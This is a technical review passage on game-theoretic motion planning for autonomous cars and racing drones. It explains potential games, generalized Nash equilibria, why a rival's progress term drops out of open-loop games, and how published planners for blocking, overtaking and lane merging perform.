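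In every row, moving from 11 m to 12 m raises A's cost by 1.5, and dropping behind B raises it by 24. Changing the objective shifts the whole row up or down by 7, so A's best position stays the same. This is true wherever B ends, so all three versions have the equilibria found earlier. The equilibria also stay the same if A is competitive and B is cooperative.

### Why the rival's progress drops out

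The result extends to whole trajectories under three assumptions about the game:

- Strategies are open-loop, so a car that considers a different plan takes the others' inputs as fixed.
- Each car's motion depends only on its own inputs.
- Collision avoidance is a hard constraint, so it limits the permitted plans but adds nothing to the costs.

Suppose also that each car's objective is separable, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends only on the car's own trajectory and a part that depends only on the others' trajectories:

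$$J^i(u) = \phi^i(u^i) + c^i(u^{-i})$$

If car $i$ switches from its equilibrium plan $u^{i*}$ to another permitted plan $u^i$, its cost changes by

$$J^i(u^i, u^{-i*}) - J^i(u^{i*}, u^{-i*}) = \phi^i(u^i) - \phi^i(u^{i*})$$

The term $c^i(u^{-i*})$ occurs in both costs and cancels. The feasible set $\Omega^i(u^{-i*})$ does not depend on the cost function. A joint plan is therefore a GNE of the game with the terms $c^i$ exactly when it is a GNE of the game without them. The proof doesn't need convexity and also works for local equilibria. The KKT conditions and their multipliers stay the same, because the derivative of $c^i$ with respect to car $i$'s own inputs is zero.

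In an open-loop game, a competitive car has no reason to get in its rival's way. The rival's plan is fixed, so braking in front of it wouldn't slow it down and would bring the cars too close together, which the constraint forbids. Car 1 can therefore never make the trade considered at the start, in which it gives up 1 m to hold car 2 back by 3 m.

### One function for all the cars

A game with separable objectives and shared constraints is a generalized potential game. This means that a single function $\Phi$, the potential, records every car's gain or loss from changing its own plan:

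$$J^i(v^i, u^{-i}) - J^i(u^i, u^{-i}) = \Phi(v^i, u^{-i}) - \Phi(u^i, u^{-i})$$

for every car $i$ and any two plans $u^i$ and $v^i$ that the others' plans permit. Here the potential is the sum of the own-trajectory costs, $\Phi(u) = \sum_i \phi^i(u^i)$, since only $\phi^i$ changes when car $i$ alone changes its plan.

As in the merging example, a permitted joint plan with the lowest possible $\Phi$ is a GNE because any switch that lowered a car's own cost would also lower $\Phi$. The minimum in that example stays at 11 m for A and 7 m for B whatever the value of $w$. An equilibrium therefore exists whenever $\Phi$ has a minimum. $\Phi$ has a minimum if the costs are continuous and the set of permitted joint plans is closed, bounded and not empty, even if that set isn't convex.

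The distance constraint has to apply to every car involved. If only B must keep the distance, A can move from 11 m back to 10 m and leave B to restore it, so the minimum of $\Phi$ is no longer an equilibrium. The rival's progress still drops out of each car's optimization in that case.

Minimizing the potential finds only some of the equilibria, because with shared constraints an equilibrium isn't always a local minimum of the potential. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* nevertheless describes every open-loop equilibrium as one. For example, A at 12 m and B at 8 m is an equilibrium, but moving both cars back together lowers the potential.

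The equilibria that this method finds have equal multipliers. A solver that minimizes $\Phi$ treats the whole problem as one optimization, with one multiplier $\lambda$ for each shared constraint. Its first-order condition for car $i$'s inputs, leaving out the private constraints, is

$$\nabla_{u^i} \phi^i(u^i) + \lambda^\top \nabla_{u^i} h(u) = 0$$

This is car $i$'s gradient condition in the game, with the same $\lambda$ for every car.

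The aggressiveness factor $\alpha$ now has a simple meaning. If B's multiplier is $\alpha\lambda$, dividing B's gradient condition by $\alpha$ gives the condition for minimizing

$$\phi^A(u^A) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\phi^B(u^B)$$

With $\alpha = 1/3$, B's cost counts three times as much as A's, and the minimum is at 11.5 m for A and 7.5 m for B, as before. The factor therefore acts as a weight in a joint optimum, much like the "selfishness factor" that Burger describes. In the races of Pustilnik and colleagues, the ego car with $\alpha = 0.05$ planned as if both drivers had agreed to count its costs 20 times as heavily as its opponent's. This interpretation holds only if all the constraints share one factor, because separate factors don't reduce to a weight on a car's cost.

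### Racing and merging formulas that contain the rival

Several published vehicle games include terms for the rival's progress that have no effect on their equilibria. In the two-car races of Pustilnik and colleagues, each car minimizes

$$(s^j_N - s^i_N) + \tfrac12 \beta \left( \|u^i_0\|^2 + \dots + \|u^i_{N-1}\|^2 \right)$$

where $s^i_N$ is its own progress at the end of the horizon, $s^j_N$ is the opponent's, and $\beta$ sets the cost of effort. Each car has its own vehicle model, the plans are open-loop, and the minimum distance is a hard constraint, so $s^j_N$ drops out. The races would have gone the same way if each car had simply maximized its own progress. The same cancellation explains the blocking car that makes way in their three-car example, because its interest in delaying car 2 also drops out.

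Zhang and Tsiotras use a similar term in their merging benchmark. Each car's cost penalizes effort and deviations from the target lane and speed, then subtracts $\gamma \sum_{j \ne i} p^j_{x,k}$, a constant times the sum of the other cars' positions along the road. They describe this as a progress reward that encourages a car to overtake or keep its lead. However, the term lowers a car's cost when the others get further along the road, so it would be cooperative if it affected the car's behavior. It has no effect because its derivatives with respect to the car's own variables are zero, so the solver takes the same steps without it.

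They also write that this coupling makes merging a general-sum game, unlike their intersection benchmark, which has no such term. Merging is indeed a general-sum game, but the cars in both benchmarks influence one another only through the distance constraints, so any difference in difficulty must come from the road layout, the targets and the starting positions.

Kim and colleagues write that potential games are restricted to cooperative scenarios and cannot describe objectives with zero-sum components. This is too broad. In a race, the progress terms $s^1 - s^2$ and $s^2 - s^1$ sum to zero, but each is separable. If the other costs depend only on each car's own trajectory, the race has the potential

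$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \left( \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell^i_k(x^i_k, u^i_k) - s^i_N \right)$$

Kim and colleagues use a function of this form for their cooperative junction. A race and a junction have different equilibria because the roads and vehicle models differ, not because of the sign of the rival's progress.

Some competitive games have no potential. In the small racing game with a broken-down car in the middle of the track, one of the two cars can always lower its cost by 2 by switching sides, so a potential would have to fall by 2 with each switch. After four switches, both cars are back to their original plans, but the potential would have fallen by 8. This is impossible because a function has only one value for each joint plan.

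### When the objective does matter

Some competitive objectives don't separate, such as one that gives each car in the merging example a bonus worth 8 units of cost for finishing in front. This bonus depends on both positions at once. With A at 6 m and B at 10 m, A could now cut its cost from 8 to 0 by going ahead to 14 m, so these positions are no longer an equilibrium. When B is first, A's equilibrium positions now range from 7 to 9 m instead of 6 to 8 m. Rewarding cars for finishing in front therefore gives different equilibria from rewarding them for the size of their lead.

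Soft penalties also make each car's cost depend on both trajectories. A separate term for the rival's progress still does not affect the equilibria, but adding or subtracting the rival's whole cost, including its collision penalty, does. Adding it counts the penalty for closeness twice, while subtracting it can cancel the penalty.

A rival who reacts makes the objective matter even with hard constraints. Suppose A goes first and commits to its position before B chooses. B then stops 4 m behind A, or at its own target if there is room, so A's choice influences $x_B$. If B stays 4 m behind, A minimizes

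$$\tfrac12 (x_A - 10)^2 + w\,(x_A - 4)$$

and chooses $x_A = 10 - w$. A competitive A stops 1 m short of its target to hold B back, while a cooperative A goes 1 m past it to make room. Feedback strategies can have the same effect.

Replanning with open-loop strategies doesn't have this effect by itself, but the final term of the cost can. Kim and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the outcome of an interaction, given both cars' states at the end of the short plan. The ego car's final state affects how far the rival will get afterwards, so the estimate doesn't separate into a term for each car, and it matters whether the training rewarded or penalized the rival's progress. In their simpler planners, which use a fixed forecast of the rival's progress, it makes no difference whether that progress is rewarded or penalized.

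The objective can also affect which equilibrium a planner selects. If the planner compares equilibria by the sum of the full costs $J_A + J_B$, the terms with $w$ matter again. With A first, the lowest sum is at $x_B = 7 - w$. For competitive cars, this criterion favours equilibria in which both cars make less progress, because each car's progress is a cost to the other. The objective does not affect the selection if the planner uses equal multipliers or a fixed $\alpha$.

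The table gives A's and B's final positions with A first.

| Objective | All open-loop equilibria | Equilibrium with the lowest full sum | A commits before B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 10–12 m and 6–8 m | 10 m and 6 m | 9 m and 5 m |
| Selfish | 10–12 m and 6–8 m | 11 m and 7 m | 10 m and 6 m |
| Cooperative | 10–12 m and 6–8 m | 12 m and 8 m | 11 m and 7 m |

The competitive outcome in the last column is not an open-loop equilibrium. With B fixed at 5 m, A would gain by moving forward to its target. A stays at 9 m only because B would follow.

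### Planners that minimize a potential

A potential lets engineers find an equilibrium with software written for a single vehicle. Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr did this in *Potential iLQR* (2021) for robots with soft collision penalties. Their planner requires the two robots in each pair to penalize closeness to each other identically, but different pairs can have different penalties.

The potential then contains every robot's own tracking cost and each pair's penalty once. The sum of all the robots' costs would contain each penalty twice, so the equilibrium found by minimizing the potential is not generally the social optimum. The planner minimizes the potential with iLQR, an established method that repeatedly approximates the motion as linear and the cost as quadratic. In one experiment, two quadcopters swapped places and avoided each other by changing altitude.

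Fabiani and Grammatico (2020), in *Multi-Vehicle Automated Driving as a Generalized Mixed-Integer Potential Game*, added discrete choices of lane and indicators to each car's continuous choices of speed and acceleration on a multi-lane motorway. Hard rules keep a safe distance within each lane and prevent a car from jumping past another between two time steps. If two neighbouring cars signal to swap lanes at the same time, the car in the lower lane must stay there. Each car's cost depends only on its own speed and lane, so the sum of the costs is a potential.

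The cars take turns computing a best response, and a car changes its plan only if this lowers its cost by at least a small amount $\varepsilon$. Every change therefore lowers the potential by at least $\varepsilon$. The potential cannot fall below zero, so the changes eventually stop at a point where no car can lower its cost by more than $\varepsilon$. This guarantee requires the cars to take turns and to start from a permitted plan. When both cars in the merging example updated at once, they cycled forever, although their game has a potential. Even when the cars take turns, they can stop at an equilibrium that doesn't minimize the potential, such as A at 12 m and B at 8 m.

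In a simulation with nine cars on three lanes, the method reached an approximate equilibrium in 27 iterations, at about 70 ms per optimization, so it took roughly 2 seconds to compute a plan covering 12 seconds. In another simulation, one car joined a platoon while another left it. When the cars exchanged complete plans, the joining car slowed down and merged at the fourth step. When they had the same objectives but exchanged only their next actions and replanned each time, it accelerated and took the vacated place at the third step. Exchanging only the next actions guarantees safe decisions only for the next step.

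Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, use graphs of convex sets to compute best responses. With the other cars' plans fixed, each lane at each time step contains a few free gaps. Each gap, with the positions and speeds the car could have there, is a node in the graph. An edge joins two gaps at successive time steps if the car can drive from one to the other, and the path that minimizes the car's objective is its best response. The solver relaxes the yes-or-no choice of each edge to a number between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex. If these numbers are all still 0 or 1 in the solution, it is an exact best response.

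Käfer and colleagues assume that no car's objective rewards or penalizes the other cars, but their planner would find the same plans if separable terms of this kind were added. In a simulation with six cars, two of which had to merge from an ending lane, the method converged after two rounds. It took 297 seconds on a laptop to plan about 9 seconds of driving, so it is far from real-time use. In 100 random scenarios with four cars, the potential fell with every round, as the theory predicts, but this decrease doesn't measure how much a car could still gain by changing its plan. The equilibrium reached can depend on the starting plans and the order in which the cars update.

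*Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* addresses this dependence on the starting plan. Its planner generates paths that pass the other robots on different sides, combines them into joint plans, and ranks the combinations by length, smoothness and crowding. It then minimizes the potential separately for each of the best few, with constraints that keep each robot on its assigned side, and chooses the result with the lowest cost. A penalty discourages the robots from switching sides each time they replan.

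In 100 simulated trials with three robots, the average completion time was 16.06 seconds, compared with 17.73 seconds for a potential-game planner that started from straight paths. The average minimum distance between robots was 2.53 m, compared with 2.06 m, and the paths were about 3% longer. Much of the improvement probably comes from exploring more passing orders, since both planners added up the robots' own tracking and effort costs. But they also used different reference paths and collision constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

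The number of combinations limits the method to small groups. With a full solve at each step, planning took 44 ms on average for three robots, 74 ms for four, 232 ms for five and 1,269 ms for six. At ten updates per second, only the groups of three and four would, on average, finish within the 100 ms available.

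## What do equilibrium planners do in a race?

A racing driver who is ahead but slower can still win by blocking, or driving a line that gives up some progress to keep the car behind from passing. Blocking is hard to obtain from an open-loop equilibrium because each car treats its rival's plan as fixed and so sees no gain in obstructing it. The leader therefore blocks in such an equilibrium only if blocking is also its best permitted plan for other reasons. This was true of the blocking car in Pustilnik and Borrelli's three-car race, because driving forward took effort and brought it no benefit.

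### Choosing from a table of trajectories

In *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, Liniger and Lygeros (2017) give each of two cars a finite list of candidate trajectories and calculate the payoffs for every pair. A car's payoff is its progress along the track, or a negative number if it leaves the track or collides. In their "blocking game", the car that is ahead at the end of the horizon also receives a bonus. The table shows one of their examples with a bonus of 0.5. It lists the leader's payoff first and omits the trajectories that leave the track.

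| Leader | Follower stays behind | Follower tries gap 1 | Follower tries gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| closes gap 1 | 1.33, 0.81 | collision | 0.83, 1.36 |
| closes both gaps | 1.35, 0.81 | collision | collision |
| drives straight | 1.38, 0.81 | 0.88, 1.40 | collision |

If the leader commits first, it closes both gaps, the follower stays behind, and the leader gets 1.35. Either of the leader's other choices would let the follower pass. If both cars choose at the same time, this outcome isn't an equilibrium, because the leader would get a higher payoff by driving straight while the follower stays behind. The follower passes in every Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Liniger and Lygeros name only one, in which the leader drives straight and the follower uses gap 1, but their payoffs also give a second, in which the leader closes gap 1 and the follower uses gap 2.

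The paper proves that a leader that commits first will block whenever a block exists and the bonus outweighs the lost progress. In the example, a bonus of only 0.03 is enough. The paper also proves that when the cars choose simultaneously, a block is an equilibrium only if it would also be one without the bonus.

Liniger and Lygeros then simulated 500 races between miniature cars with identical engines but different driving styles. Each race lasted 40 seconds, or about four laps. They compared the blocking game with two games without a bonus. Only the follower has to avoid collisions in the "sequential game", while both cars do in the "cooperative game", although each still maximizes only its own progress. The leader committed first in all three games.

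| Game | Overtakes | Races in which the first leader finished ahead | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 113 | 384 | 0.54% |
| Cooperative | 857 | 292 | 0.46% |
| Blocking | 414 | 329 | 0.53% |

The bonus halved the number of overtakes compared with the cooperative game. But leaders defended their position best in the sequential game, where they drove their fastest line and left the follower to brake. Liniger and Lygeros write that this also caused more and deeper collisions. They counted any overlap of more than 1 cm between the 12 cm long cars as a collision. The collision probabilities don't correspond to whole numbers of races out of 500, so they are probably shares of time steps. Some contacts happened because the controller that follows the chosen trajectory ignores the other car.

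Only the sequential game came close to running in real time. The other two games require a collision check for every pair of trajectories. This took about 0.3 seconds on average and almost two minutes at worst, while the planner was supposed to update every 20 ms.

### A credit for tightening the rival's constraint

Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, let neither player move first and changed the objective instead. Let $s^{j*}(u^i)$ be the most progress that rival $j$ can make if the ego drone $i$ follows plan $u^i$. The ego drone maximizes

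$$s^i(u^i) - \eta\, s^{j*}(u^i)$$

where the weight $\eta \ge 0$ determines how much it values holding the rival back.

The function $s^{j*}$ has no simple formula, but the rival's KKT conditions give its slope. Suppose one shared constraint $h(u^i, u^j) \le 0$ is active for the rival, with multiplier $\mu^j$. At the rival's best plan, $\nabla_{u^j} s^j = \mu^j \nabla_{u^j} h$. If the ego drone changes its plan by a small amount $du^i$, the rival has to adjust its own by some $du^j$ that keeps $h$ at zero, so $(\nabla_{u^i} h)^\top du^i + (\nabla_{u^j} h)^\top du^j = 0$. The rival's best progress then changes by

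$$ds^{j*} = \mu^j (\nabla_{u^j} h)^\top du^j = -\mu^j (\nabla_{u^i} h)^\top du^i$$

This is the shadow price again. For a minimum distance, the rival loses $\mu^j$ metres of progress for every metre that the ego drone moves towards it. The planner therefore adds the sensitivity term

$$\eta \sum_k \mu^j_k\, \beta_k^\top p^i_k$$

to the ego drone's objective, where $\beta_k$ is the unit vector from the ego drone to the rival's predicted position at step $k$. If the rival has room to spare, $\mu^j_k$ is zero and the ego drone simply flies as far as it can. If the ego drone is in the rival's way, the term rewards it for moving sideways into the rival's path, even though this uses up some of its limited speed.

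The merging example shows which plans this favours. With A first, A now pays $\eta\mu_B$ for each metre it moves forward, because this gives B more room. B gains $\eta\mu_A$ for each metre it moves forward, because this pushes A. The gradient conditions become

$$x_A - 10 + \eta\mu_B - \mu_A = 0, \qquad x_B - 8 - \eta\mu_A + \mu_B = 0$$

These match the conditions of the original game if $\lambda_A = \mu_A - \eta\mu_B$ and $\lambda_B = \mu_B - \eta\mu_A$. The plan can be a GNE of the original game only if both differences are nonnegative.

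With $\eta = 0.5$, the new conditions hold for every position of B from 4 to 10 m, while the original game has equilibria only from 6 to 8 m. The term keeps all the old equilibria and adds plans that are not equilibria of the original game. In one of these, A blocks B at 4 m by stopping at 8 m, 2 m short of its target. A would choose the same position if it moved first and subtracted half of B's cost from its own.

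Spica and colleagues state that any solution their iterations converge to satisfies the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium. But their proof also requires each player's multiplier to be at least $\eta$ times the other's, and the block at 8 m and 4 m doesn't meet that condition. They suggest making the weight very small. In the merging example, a weight of 0.1 narrows the solutions to those between 5.8 and 8.2 m, a few of which still aren't equilibria.

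In the merging example, the sensitivity term doesn't steer the players towards an equilibrium that suits one of them, although Prignoli and colleagues describe it as a way to do so. If both cars start at their targets, iterated best response ends at the same plans with or without the term, because each car's own distance constraint already stops it from moving closer to the other. The term has more effect on a wide track, where the leader can move sideways.

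Spica and colleagues ran 900 simulated races between a drone with a top speed of 0.5 m/s and one with a top speed of 0.6 m/s. The slower drone always started ahead. When the game planner flew the faster drone, it overtook a predictive planner in about 30% of races. When it flew the slower drone, it kept its lead in the vast majority of races. The game planner was often too cautious when overtaking because it predicted that its opponent would block.

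Spica and colleagues ran no races between two predictive planners, so the results don't show how often a slower drone would keep its lead without blocking. The predictive planner was also a weak opponent, since it assumed its rival would fly straight ahead at full speed, even in bends. They don't report how often the drones touched. In a hardware test, two quadrotors used the game planner, but the indoor track was too small for overtaking.

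In *Game Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-robot Racing*, Wang, Spica and Schwager (2020) extended the term to several opponents. In *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) adapted the planner to cars by adding the kinematic bicycle model. They report blocking, faking and opportunistic overtaking, and their planner significantly outperformed a predictive one in simulation and in races between two small-scale cars. It also did so with a full-size car against a simulated opponent, where the two could not touch.

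### Planning as the leader

A planner can also solve the leader's problem directly. This is a bilevel problem, an optimization problem that contains another one, because the leader must work out the follower's best response to each of its own plans. It is difficult because this response can change abruptly when a constraint becomes active. In the merging example with A as leader, this happens when A ends at 12 m, where B just reaches its target.

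Cinar and Laine (2024), in *Does bilevel optimization result in more competitive racing behavior?*, handle this by dividing the problem into pieces, one for each set of active constraints. They prove that a plan is a local solution only if it is locally optimal in every piece that contains it. For example, the plan with A at 12 m and B at 8 m belongs to two pieces, one where B is at its target and one where B is held back. A cannot do better than 12 m in the first, but a competitive A can improve in the second by moving back to 9 m, so the plan is not a local solution.

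Cinar and Laine used this method to test whether planning as the leader makes a simulated car more competitive. Each of two cars could plan as a leader, as a follower, for a Nash equilibrium, or around a forecast that the rival would keep its speed, giving 16 pairings. The car behind was responsible for avoiding a collision, and both were responsible when side by side. The model included air resistance and drafting, the advantage of driving in another car's slipstream. Cinar and Laine expected the more elaborate reasoning to help, but call the results "somewhat surprising".

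They also point out that nobody assigns the roles of leader and follower in a real race. If both cars plan as leaders, each relies on the other to give way. The constraint on the car behind reduces this danger when one car is clearly ahead, but not when they are level.

### An approximate potential for whole races

*α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024) models racing beyond the next few seconds. Each car follows a feedback strategy, and its value is its expected long-term gain in progress relative to its best-placed rival. Because a car's strategy affects how its rivals drive, their progress no longer drops out of its optimization, and the game has no obvious exact potential.

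The method instead learns an approximate potential $\Phi$. When one car changes its strategy, the change in $\Phi$ differs from the change in that car's value by at most $\delta$. (This error is the α in the name and is unrelated to the aggressiveness factor.) A maximum of $\Phi$ is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which no car can gain more than $\delta$ by changing its strategy alone. If the optimizer falls short of the maximum, the shortfall is added to this bound.

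Each strategy has only five parameters, which keeps this search manageable. One determines how closely the car follows its reference line, and another scales its speed. The other three control how far the line shifts away from another car to overtake it or towards it to block it. Blocking is therefore built into the strategies, and the planner only has to decide when to use it. The result is an approximate equilibrium among strategies of this form, so a car might still gain by driving in some other way.

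Kalaria and colleagues trained neural networks on 4,000 simulated races with three cars. On the training data, the median error of the potential was about 2% of the range of values. According to the learned values, the ego car could have gained at most about 3% of that range during a race by changing its parameters. They then ran 99 simulated races against each type of opponent, with both opponents in a race using the same method.

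| Opponents | α-RACER's wins | First opponent's wins | Second opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, more short-sighted | 61 | 28 | 10 |
| Same method, more far-sighted | 52 | 40 | 7 |
| Same method, 400 training races | 76 | 16 | 7 |
| Iterated best response | 73 | 22 | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | 91 | 7 | 1 |

Three equally good cars would win about 33 races each if their starting positions gave none of them an advantage. The ego car started equally often in each of three areas, but the first opponent always started ahead of the second.

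The last two comparisons are weak evidence about equilibrium planning itself. The best-response opponents planned only 2 seconds ahead, and in one race, one of them overtook on a straight but lost the place in the next bend. Kalaria and colleagues wrote their own versions of these opponents and acknowledge that further training could improve the reinforcement-learning cars.

The simulation also replaced contact with a time penalty. If two cars came too close, the one in front lost half its speed and the one behind lost two thirds. Kalaria and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so a winning car may have had several such incidents.

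### Rules that bind one car

Many racing rules about blocking and overtaking constrain only one of the two cars. A one-sided constraint can reduce a continuous range of equilibria to a single one. In the merging example, this happens when A goes first and only B has to keep the distance.

In the planner of Prignoli and colleagues, the attacker gains the right of way when it is less than two car lengths behind the defender and at least half a car width to one side. From then on, the defender must leave a space of 1.5 car widths on that side, or as much as was available when the attacker gained the right of way. The attacker must avoid collisions throughout. Prignoli and colleagues don't give the defender the same duty, because an attacker could exploit it to force the defender off its line.

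In 100 simulated attempts on the layout of the Modena racetrack, the attacker completed 96% of its overtakes with the rule-aware planner and 29% with a planner that used a forecast of the defender that ignored the rules. The second planner often abandoned the attempt where the racing line crosses the track, because it predicted that the defender would follow the line and close the gap, whereas the rule-aware planner accounted for the defender's obligation to leave space.

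The attacker could also accelerate harder than the defender, which always obeyed the rules and knew the attacker's whole plan. The 96% therefore shows what an attacker can gain by relying on its opponent to follow a rule. Prignoli and colleagues don't report collision counts.

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one car's planner has no information about the rules. Under the "one-motion rule", a defender may move across to block only once. Under the "enough-space rule", it may not cut in on a clearly faster attacker that is passing along the edge of the track.

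These rules are difficult to write as smooth constraints because whether a car has broken them depends on its trajectory over several seconds. The planner therefore works on two levels. On the upper level, the cars take turns choosing to drive left or right of the centre line, and a tree search looks for the best sequence of choices. On the lower level, iterated best response computes a GNE that follows these choices and keeps the cars' centres at least 1.8 m apart. The upper level then scores the result by each car's lead and subtracts a large penalty if the defender has broken a rule.

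Huang and colleagues simulated 50 starting positions on a straight and 50 in a corner. In the main examples, the attacker could drive at 12 m/s and the defender at 10 m/s. The table shows the results on the straight, where a negative lead means the attacker finished behind.

| Who knows the rule | Attacker's mean lead, one-motion rule | Violations | Attacker's mean lead, enough-space rule | Violations |
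|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither car | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both cars | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
| Only the attacker | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Only the defender | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

The attacker finished ahead on average only when both cars' planners accounted for the one-motion rule, and the same was true in the corner. If only the defender's planner accounted for it, the attacker never tried the second move that would have taken it past the defender. If only the attacker's planner did, the attacker made this move, but the defender blocked it illegally.

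Huang and colleagues describe the violation rates as percentages of frames, but all the rates are multiples of 2%, so they are more likely shares of the 50 races. They ran the study entirely in simulation and reported average leads but no counts of overtakes or collisions.

### What a planning delay does at speed

Most of these comparisons don't separate the quality of a plan from the time it takes to compute. *Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) varies the two independently in drone races. Its game planner uses the PATH solver to find an equilibrium, which takes about 60 ms on average but sometimes more than 2 seconds. The simplest alternative, which is much faster, plans around a forecast that the rival will keep its current velocity.

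The drone behind is the attacker and is allowed to fly 1 m/s faster than the defender. The attacker loses if it comes within 0.35 m of the defender, so a "collision" in this study doesn't necessarily mean contact. Otherwise, the drone that leads for longer wins. Each comparison consisted of 120 simulated races on three tracks, and each pair raced twice from every starting position, swapping roles for the second race.

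When the simulation paused while the drones planned, the game planner won every race, and the predictive planner never overtook it. When Papuc and colleagues added an artificial delay to the game planner, it won fewer races as the delay grew. In a third test, where the simulation kept running during planning, the game planner still dominated when the attacker's top speed was 2 m/s but lost its advantage at 3 m/s.

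At 3 m/s, a drone covers 18 cm in 60 ms, about half of the required distance, and 6 m in 2 seconds. After such a long delay, the game planner's drone had no valid commands left and drifted off the track. But it never lost because of a collision, while the predictive planner caused many of its own collisions.

To reduce the delay, Papuc and colleagues spent about three hours training neural networks to play the game. The trained planner computes each plan in 3.5 ms. At the higher speed, it beat both the original game planner and the predictive planner, even while the simulation kept running. It also beat a better predictive planner, which forecasts the line the rival would fly if alone on the track.

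These results show less about strategy than they seem to. The rival's progress is a separate term in each drone's cost function, so, as before, it doesn't affect the drone's choice of plan. The penalty for coming too close applies only to the attacker. The defender's best plan therefore doesn't depend on the attacker, and an exact equilibrium is the defender's solo plan together with the attacker's best response to it, as in the sequential game of Liniger and Lygeros. Blocking doesn't lower the game planner's cost. The game planner's advantage over the simplest predictive planner comes from a better forecast of where the defender will fly.

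The trained planner also beat the original game planner when the simulation paused for planning. A more accurate equilibrium can't explain this, since both planners were solving the same game. Papuc and colleagues suggest that training finds better local solutions. The networks also trained on states from complete simulated races with random delays and noise, which may have made them more robust.

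Real quadrotors showed the same pattern in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system tracked them and a laptop computed their plans. Each comparison had only eight races, enough to reveal a large difference between planners but not a small one. In a further test, a version of the network trained on four other tracks beat the better predictive planner on tracks outside its training set, both in simulation and on the real drones.

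## How are equilibria used for merging and crossing?

In a race, one car can gain a place only if another loses it. At a merge or a crossing, both drivers want to avoid a collision and a long wait, but each usually prefers to go first. The lorry and the car at the narrow junction, for example, prefer different equilibria, but both prefer either one to crashing or waiting for each other. A planner for ordinary traffic therefore has to determine the order in which vehicles go as well as their trajectories.

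### One merge, step by step

Suppose A is the automated car in the merging example. It first lists the gaps it could use, one ahead of B and one behind. A longer queue would have more gaps, and A could also stay in its lane and wait. Each gap fixes a passing order, and A solves the trajectory game for each order. With equal multipliers, the total cost is 1 if A goes first and 9 if it goes second. A therefore chooses to go first, carries out the first step of that plan and then replans.

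Replanning can change which car goes first. If B speeds up and its target moves from 8 m to 12 m, the total becomes 9 with A first and 1 with B first, so A should drop behind. If B's target is close to 10 m, the two totals are almost equal, and small measurement errors could make A's plan switch at every update. Planners therefore often limit how frequently a car may change its decision.

### Choosing a gap with a matrix game

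*Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2025) treats the choice of gap as a matrix game, in which each player has a short list of options and a table gives the cost of every combination. The ego car can aim for the gap ahead of or behind the nearest car in the target lane, or stay where it is. It can change lanes at once or first drive along a line between the lanes, which Zhang and colleagues call probing. A plan consists of five such decisions, one per second. The planner leaves out sequences that a human driver would not consider, such as starting to move into one gap and then switching to the other.

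The other player is the whole group of surrounding cars. Only the car directly behind the chosen gap decides whether to yield or assert itself, and the planner assumes that it sticks to this choice for the full five seconds. The rest of the group follows the traffic ahead.

To fill in the table, the planner simulates every combination with a car-following model, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car in front. A merging car is still partly in another lane, so the model multiplies its distance ahead by

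$$e^{\kappa |y^l - y^f|}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2 \log \beta}{w}$$

where $|y^l - y^f|$ is the sideways distance between the two cars and $w$ is the width of the lane. The parameter $\beta$ is larger for drivers who are less willing to yield. With $\beta = 2$, a merging car 10 m ahead counts as 40 m ahead while it is a full lane away, 20 m when it is halfway across, and 10 m once it has arrived. Probing therefore makes the following car brake before the lane change is complete.

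The costs include lost speed, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and distance from the target lane, plus a term that encourages probing. The planner penalizes collisions heavily but does not forbid them, so its solution is strictly an ordinary Nash equilibrium, not a generalized one. If the table contains several equilibria, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost. If it contains none, the planner assumes that the other cars commit first and computes the ego car's best response.

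The ego car doesn't know how willing the other driver is to yield, so it starts with a belief and updates it as it watches the other car move. The planner multiplies the group's cost for each action by one minus the probability of that action, which reduces the cost of likely actions the most. This correction is crude, as the merging example shows. Suppose B either yields and ends at 7 m or asserts itself and ends at 11 m, a collision has a cost of 100, and A is 99% sure that B will assert itself. If A goes ahead, B's adjusted cost is 0.495 for yielding and 1 for asserting itself. A going first and B yielding is therefore still an equilibrium, and it still has the lowest total cost, even though A's expected cost of going ahead is about 99.

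### Planning for more than one equilibrium

Zhang and colleagues use a second planner to protect the ego car from a wrong guess about which equilibrium the other driver is following. It computes a tree of trajectories with one branch for each possible equilibrium, and weights the branches by their probabilities. All the branches start with the same input and then follow separate plans, as in contingency planning.

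The tree splits right after the first input, so the planner assumes that the ego car will know the other driver's intention a tenth of a second later. This is optimistic, but the car builds a new tree ten times a second and repeats the matrix game five times a second. On a laptop, the matrix game took about 10.5 ms, and the tree took 1.1 ms on average and 7.2 ms at most. Burger's joint planner also optimizes the ego car's trajectory for several possible outcomes, so the car can postpone choosing a manoeuvre until the situation is clearer.

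Zhang and colleagues tested their planner on 100 four-second scenarios from recordings of real traffic at a motorway ramp. The surrounding cars either repeated their recorded movements or reacted to the ego car according to a car-following model. The table shows the results from the 2023 preprint of *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*. Distances are the average sideways distance the ego car still had to cover at the end of each scenario.

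| Planner | Collisions, recorded traffic | Distance left | Collisions, reacting traffic | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game with branches | 0% | 1.21 m | 0% | 1.09 m |
| Nash equilibrium, single plan | 0% | 1.20 m | 0% | 1.07 m |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, single plan | 1% | 1.13 m | 0% | 0.97 m |
| Assumes that others yield | 1% | 1.13 m | 0% | 0.96 m |
| Potential game | 6% | 0.78 m | 2% | 0.55 m |
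| iLQGames | 5% | 0.92 m | 1% | 0.60 m |

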